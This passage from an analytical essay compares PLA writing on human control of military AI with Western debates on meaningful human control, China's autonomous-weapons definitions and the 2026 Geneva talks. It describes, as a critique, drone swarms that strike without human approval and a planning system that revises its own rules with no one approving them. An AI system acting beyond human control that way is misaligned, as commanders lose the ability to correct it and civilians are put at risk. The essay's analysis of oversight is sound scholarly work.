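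In studying the reasons given, Lim found that operational language, about commanders, battlefields and the chain of command, outnumbered the language of Party control by well over 20 to one. This fits Metcalf's observation that PLA writing on AI ethics leaves out the Party. But some of the imbalance comes from the subject, since almost any article on command will mention commanders and battlefields, whatever its author's motive. Lim warns against reading too much into the ratio because an operational argument can serve a political purpose. An officer who defends the commander's authority may also be defending his profession against interference, including from politicians.

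### Two essays on one day

On 8 December 2026, *PLA Daily* published two essays that describe very different roles for the commander. Neither byline names an institution, so neither essay is evidence of NDU's views.

Sun Ailong and Li Chaofan warn officers against obeying the algorithm. They write that a machine can help an army do things right, but people have to decide what the right thing is. In planning, they argue, the human should be the last and most important "gate". If the system issues an instruction during the operation that conflicts with the plan, the commander should immediately take back the authority to decide.

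The commander can take back only the control he has delegated, so Sun and Li put the human in the loop during planning and on the loop during combat. They accept that units will find and strike targets autonomously, but they want the commander to keep intervening in major actions, at key points and when units reach set thresholds, because a unit focused on destruction might break the rules of engagement or cross a political red line. They also warn against too much control. Networks now let a general direct a single unit at the front, but a general who does so may lose sight of the whole battle.

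Sun and Li's alarm signal, a conflict with the plan, is easy to notice, but it may mean that the plan is out of date and the machine is right. The signal also won't appear when a machine faithfully carries out a mistaken plan. Their advice to cross-check intelligence and doubt what looks too clear is therefore at least as important as the power to take back authority.

In the other essay, Zhang Long, Zhu Lianhong and Chen Xin describe a system that announces targets to the whole force, together with a common scale of value and a limit on cost. Each unit calculates the cost of an attack from its condition, its distance and the risk to itself. The units compare results, and the most effective one "claims" the target, so no headquarters assigns it. If the enemy destroys that unit, another takes over.

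Suppose the missile launcher that the drones are searching for along the coast is worth ten points, and no unit may spend more than six. One drone is excluded because it is low on fuel and would spend seven. A second would spend four and a third five, so the second claims the launcher, and the third attacks if the second is shot down. Zhang and his co-authors describe no point at which a person approves the strike.

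Humans exercise control here mostly through preparation. The commander states his general intent, and before the battle every unit receives the same rules of engagement, target descriptions and tactical knowledge. Units may improvise within set boundaries and can coordinate without radio by watching how their neighbours move. While they are out of contact, the human is out of the loop and nobody can call them off.

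The value of this preparation depends on who sets the limits. In the essay, a planning engine turns the commander's general intent into tasks and hard constraints, so an officer would need to check that translation before the units leave. After each operation, the system looks for flaws in its own rules, then runs simulated opponents against one another to find better weights and thresholds. The essay expects this to break through the limits of human experience, which the December 2024 paper said AI could not do. It does not mention anyone who must approve the new rules. If nobody approves them, the system will gradually rewrite the limits through which people control it. Giving every unit the same knowledge is also risky because a decoy that fools one unit may fool them all.

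Both essays allow units to act on their own within limits, so they could describe parts of the same army. But when a unit reaches a threshold, Sun and Li have the commander intervene, while Zhang and his co-authors have the system readjust the other units.

### Weak officers and bad data

The PLA is also buying software for commanders. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 for their paper *China's Military AI Wish List*. They found requests for decision-support systems at several levels, from tools that use public data for strategic decisions to tools that help choose targets. The requests show what the PLA wanted, but not whether the systems work or how officers use them.

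The same researchers offered a motive in a Foreign Affairs article, *China's AI Arsenal* (2026). As Lim summarises it, they think China's leaders do not fully trust the chain of command and may look to AI to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. This would be a natural response to the "five incapables", but a purchase order for decision software does not establish that motive, since armies with confident officers buy such software too.

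Lim replies that *PLA Daily* gives almost no support to the idea of machines as substitutes for commanders. If the leadership is pursuing substitution, he argues, it is doing so against the army's stated position. But the newspaper defends a human's formal authority, and a weak officer can keep that authority by signing the orders while relying on the machine for nearly all the thinking. The PLA can therefore buy software to compensate for weak officers without contradicting the newspaper's position, but human control is most likely to be nominal when officers rely on the software in this way.

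The purges make the question more pressing. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. Lim calls them the last two men at the top with substantial operational experience. By August, only Xi Jinping and Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector, remained of the commission's seven members. In September, The Straits Times' *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) reported that the Politburo had expelled Zhang Youxia and Liu from the Party and the military. Some lower posts have since been filled. In November, The Star's *China's new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026) described new theatre commanders, identifiable by their insignia and seats at a meeting in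 Beijing.

In Lim's view, the army is insisting on experienced commanders just as it is running out of them. This shortage is a problem for the argument from creativity and judgment, which depends on commanders being good. It matters much less to the argument from responsibility, because a novice can be held responsible for a decision just as a veteran can.

His second objection, about data, is stronger. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear may report whatever seems safe. Software that draws on readiness reports, supply records or personnel files will take in that false information. Systems that rely on sensors, such as those that track submarines, are much less exposed, so the danger is greatest in the tools that would help a weak commander to plan. Lim documents no system that has failed in this way, but the leadership worries about false reports. Disciplinary rules that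 the Central Military Commission issued at the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results".

*PLA Daily* discusses the two halves of the problem separately. Lim found about 340 articles on AI and data quality, with the annual count rising from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025. Mentions of data fabrication rose from six in all of 2025 to 24 in the first half of 2026. He found no article that connected officers' fear of the purges with the data that military AI depends on. Perhaps no author has seen the connection, or perhaps nobody can print it in the commission's newspaper. Lim accepts that public sources cannot show which explanation is right.

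The problem affects human commanders as well. Suppose only 60 of a brigade's 100 vehicles run, but its frightened commander reports that 90 do. A planning system will design an attack for 90 vehicles, so every option it offers will be too ambitious. Fuel records or sensors on the vehicles might expose the lie, if someone has connected them to the system. The general with the final say reads the same report, and he will correct the plan only if he has another way to find out how many vehicles run.

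## How the Chinese arguments compare with Western debates on meaningful human control

Since 2013, Western campaigners, philosophers and lawyers have argued about the difference between having the final say and having control. A general who approves a plan based on a false count of vehicles, for example, has the final say but little control. Most of this debate has been about a single weapon and a single strike, whereas PLA authors start from the problem of how an officer can keep commanding an army full of machines. The two groups give different reasons for human control, but by 2026 some American and Chinese writers were recommending similar arrangements.

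### Meaningful control and appropriate judgment

The demand for "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article that requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. In April 2013, the group responded to the British government's assurance that weapons would always be under human control by asking what that meant and calling for meaningful human control over each individual attack. The word "meaningful" rules out an operator who presses a button whenever the computer shows a target, but it does not specify how much the operator must know or how long they need to think.

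Two philosophers, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, gave the phrase a stricter content in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of moral responsibility in which people control an action if it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. For a weapon, this gives two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If those reasons or facts changed, the behaviour would change too.
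- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do, and must also understand that others may rightly hold that person responsible for the result.

Suppose a school bus stops beside the missile launcher the drones have found on the coast. The officers who sent the drones would want them to wait. If the software cannot recognise a bus, the group fails the tracking condition. If it can, but nobody in the chain understands when it will hold fire, the group fails the tracing condition.

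Approving each strike is neither necessary nor sufficient for control in this sense. An operator who approves 30 proposals a minute may meet neither condition, while drones that nobody is watching could in principle meet both. The account also distinguishes obedience from responsiveness to moral reasons, which the concept of Party control conflates. A weapon that reliably carries out Beijing's orders meets the tracking condition only if it also responds to moral reasons, such as the presence of the children on the bus.

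Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The American standard does not include the word "meaningful". Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The exceptions include supervised systems that defend ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

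In 2026, American writers still treated the directive as the governing rule but disagreed about what it requires. Annett and Giordano (2026), two scholars at the US National Defense University, read it in *Losing the Loop* as requiring human involvement in every engagement by an AI-based system. Michael Santoro, a management professor at Santa Clara University who wrote for the Modern War Institute at West Point, points out that it does not require a human in the loop for every decision to use force. Santoro's reading fits the wording better, because "appropriate" can mean approving every shot for one weapon and setting limits in advance for another, and the Pentagon decides which.

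### China's five features

China's public position sounds stricter than that of the United States. In April 2018, its delegation to the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons supported a ban on using fully autonomous ones, but not on developing them. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* reports that China has since consistently maintained that such weapons must stay under meaningful human control to comply with the laws of war.

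How much the ban would cover depends on the definition. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and lists five basic features of an unacceptable weapon:

1. It carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
2. No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
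4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

The paper proposes prohibiting only weapons that have all five features, so a weapon lacking any one of them would fall outside the ban. When Canada questioned the emphasis on lethality at a session in July 2022, China replied that nobody could single out one feature and that the five belonged together, according to Acheson's *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons* (2022).

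It is easy to build a weapon that falls outside the ban. Suppose the drones over the coast hunted people instead of launchers, chose their targets without human supervision, and learned from each attack. If a button at headquarters could end the mission, the drones would lack the third feature, that the weapon cannot be stopped, and the ban would not apply even if nobody was monitoring them. A list of permitted targets would also take them outside the ban, since only a weapon that kills regardless of its target has the fourth feature. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, and few armies would want a weapon that might turn on their own troops.

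China's paper also sets conditions for weapons it would not ban. To be acceptable, a weapon must always be under human control, must comply with the laws of war, and must be something that people can suspend at any time. Taken literally, these conditions would exclude the self-organising units that Zhang, Zhu and Chen described in *PLA Daily* in December 2026. Those units carry target descriptions, so they are not indiscriminate and would escape the ban, but nobody can suspend them while they are out of contact. The paper has no category for weapons that are neither banned nor acceptable, and it lets each country choose its own measures for regulating the acceptable ones.

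In *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Ingvild Bode (2023) argue that China repeatedly supports a ban on autonomous weapons while deliberately defining them narrowly, to keep them separate from the uses of AI it considers beneficial. They don't see this as simple duplicity, because Chinese economic policy, science, defence and diplomacy each produce their own ideas of acceptable autonomy, which pull the country's position in different directions. According to the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, Bode later said that the proposed prohibitions left out much of what armies already do, and that China had sought more flexibility as its relations with the United States changed.

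Chinese delegates whom Qiao-Franco and Bode interviewed rejected the charge. The online post *China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes their account, in which the delegates expected weapons with no human oversight to become real soon, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. On that view the ban is early, like the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which China's paper cites as a model. States agreed to that ban before any army had used such weapons widely. It is also narrow, covering lasers designed to blind but not range-finders or target markers. A similarly limited ban on autonomous weapons might win over military powers that would reject a broad one.

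The main European alternative is not obviously wider on this point either. In 2022 seven European states, including France and Germany, proposed outlawing lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. A government could argue that the button at headquarters takes its drones out of that category as well. The European proposal is stronger on the remaining weapons, for which states would commit to appropriate human control and to preserving human accountability.

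The precedent supports a narrow ban, but it does not explain why China requires all five features. A ban on any lethal weapon that nobody can stop would also be narrow and early, and it would be much harder to evade. Requiring a weapon also to be indiscriminate and to exceed human expectations exempts the weapons armies are most likely to build. Qiao-Franco and Bode's interpretation is therefore more convincing than the delegates', although an outcome that suits China's weapons programmes does not prove what its diplomats intended.

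### A strike or a whole force

Article 36 wanted control over individual attacks, and the UN talks have covered only weapons that select and attack targets. PLA writers on command usually discuss the plan, the staff and the movement of a whole force. A commander can control a campaign in their sense, by setting its aim and changing its direction, even if no person judges any particular strike. It is also possible for operators to approve every strike carefully in a campaign that software had largely planned.

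A treaty limited to strikes would therefore miss much of what the PLA is writing about and buying. AutoNorms, a research team that includes Bode and Qiao-Franco, considers the international debate on AI decision-support systems underdeveloped and wants human oversight throughout the targeting process. PLA authors have thought more about such systems than diplomats have, because they started with the commander's staff work rather than the weapon.

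The two debates also differ about who should exercise control. Campaigners usually focus on the operator at the screen, while PLA authors focus on the commander. The American directive names both. The main treaty on protecting civilians in war, to which China is a party, puts the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". This wording does not single out the operator, and it can include a commander who sets the limits for an autonomous mission hours before it starts. But to meet the duty, the commander has to know enough about the targets and the software to foresee what the drones will do.

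The two debates differ most in their reasons for human control. Western campaigners appeal to the law and to human dignity. On dignity, they argue that a machine cannot recognise the person it kills as a person, so letting it decide is wrong even if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier. PLA authors more often say that commanders fight better with control in human hands, or that only a commander can bear responsibility, and the Party's demand for obedience underlies both arguments. Better machines weaken the argument from effectiveness but not the one from dignity. The argument from dignity hardly applies to an attack on an empty launcher, however, which is why Stop Killer Robots, an alliance of campaign groups, wants a separate prohibition on systems designed to target humans.

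The divide is partly between China and the West. The larger one, found in both China and the United States, is between people who want to restrain weapons and people who have to fight with them. American officers also care about speed and effectiveness, and Hong's 2021 column in *PLA Daily* appealed to law and ethics. China's diplomats speak of the "dignity of mankind" in their 2022 paper and call weapons with all five features "anti-human".

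### American critics of last-moment approval

That divide helps explain why military writers on both sides have reached similar views about when people should exercise control. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, call the usual American answer, that no machine may kill without human approval, "as obvious as it is wrong". By the time a person decides whether to approve a strike, they argue, algorithms have already positioned forces and ranked targets, so the person can choose only from the remaining options. The same problem arises with PLA command systems that draft the commander's options. Annett and Giordano want programmers to build the commander's intent into the software beforehand, because requiring approval at every earlier step would be too slow.

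Santoro reaches a similar conclusion with an example in which intelligence has linked a threat to a white van and soldiers see many white vans. Any rule for deciding which to attack will miss some bombs and hit some innocent drivers. If two of 100 vans carry bombs, a sensitive setting might flag ten vans, including both with bombs, while a strict one might flag two, including one with a bomb. The sensitive setting stops one more bomb but puts seven more harmless vans at risk. Santoro argues that commanders and lawyers should settle that trade-off in advance, because a tired soldier with seconds to decide will do so inconsistently. Operators would then monitor the system for signs of failure, such as a drift in its pattern of attacks, rather than second-guess individual targets.

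Critics of this view usually reply that combat is too varied for any model. Santoro answers that a frightened person would probably also fail in a situation too strange for a model. But a person who is unsure can hold fire, and a veto can only prevent strikes. Where waiting does little harm, even a mediocre human check may save lives, though waiting may be the worst choice against an incoming missile. Santoro also assumes that the operator has no information that the system lacks, but a soldier who sees children climb into the van knows something that the model may be unable to represent.

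Monitoring for drift is also limited because a pattern appears only after many strikes. It suits a long campaign against small targets, but it cannot protect against a single mistaken attack that starts a war. Annett and Giordano deal with this by requiring human approval when a system reaches set escalation thresholds, along with decision logs that investigators can check. Sun and Li made almost the same proposal in *PLA Daily* in December 2026, and the planning engine in the essay by Zhang, Zhu and Chen resembles Annett and Giordano's idea of building in the commander's intent. None of this shows that either side copied the other, since both face the same shortage of time.

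Some Western governments had already accepted part of the reasoning. In 2022 Canada told the UN talks that control over a weapon's whole life cycle need not mean real-time control in every case. The philosophers' two conditions also allow for this, but under them, moving control earlier looks harder than the military writers suggest. A system that carries out a commander's intent meets the tracing condition only if someone understands how the software has interpreted that intent. Annett and Giordano count "upstream design authority" as meaningful human involvement, so an engineer who never sees the battle could provide that involvement. They also concede that spreading authority among designers, commanders and operators makes it less clear who caused a result.

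Santoro would also spread responsibility among engineers, buyers and commanders. He proposes judging them as armies already judge soldiers, by distinguishing honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. This is fairer than blaming the last person to touch the system, but it undercuts the claim in *PLA Daily* that only a commander can bear the responsibility of war. If an engineer can be held responsible for a badly tested classifier, the need for responsibility is a reason to have accountable people throughout the chain and no longer a special reason to give the commander the final say.

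### The nuclear statement and the Geneva talks

The case for leaving the final decision to a human is clearest for nuclear weapons, because there is no pattern of earlier launches to learn from. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's agreement was new, since the United States had already made a similar commitment with Britain and France in 2022. The statement covers the decision to launch and provides no means of checking compliance. It also doesn't limit the software used to detect incoming missiles, so a president who had ten minutes to decide and relied on a false warning would still satisfy it.

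Donald Trump and Xi went further in November 2026, at least in the American account. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two leaders, who had met in Shenzhen, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview, he also gave a narrower version, that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. A general who orders an offensive and then leaves every strike to machines would comply with the narrower version. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

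While the two leaders were meeting, UN talks in Geneva were failing to produce a treaty. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. A Dutch-chaired group of experts had been drafting the elements of a possible agreement since 2024. By 4 September 2026, 76 states, including 70 of the convention's parties, supported using that draft as the basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts adopted a text the next day, and campaigners accused the United States and Russia of trying to weaken it, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

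The convention's review conference in November had to decide what to do with it. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter article from an advocacy group that favours a treaty, reports that at about two in the morning on the last night, the draft still asked states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected, and by half past three the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that states now have until 2028 to elaborate a possible accord, with no commitment to make it binding.

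Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, lists China among the states that expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one. It also reports that the United States pointed to the talks between Trump and Xi but remained reluctant to accept binding rules. China gives up little by supporting a protocol as long as its own definition stands, since a ban on weapons with all five features would hardly affect the PLA. In a paper for the convention's 2025 meeting, China (2025) did not repeat the five features, but it called the convention the most appropriate forum and backed decisions by consensus. The consensus rule lets China support a protocol and still block any version that covers more than it wants.
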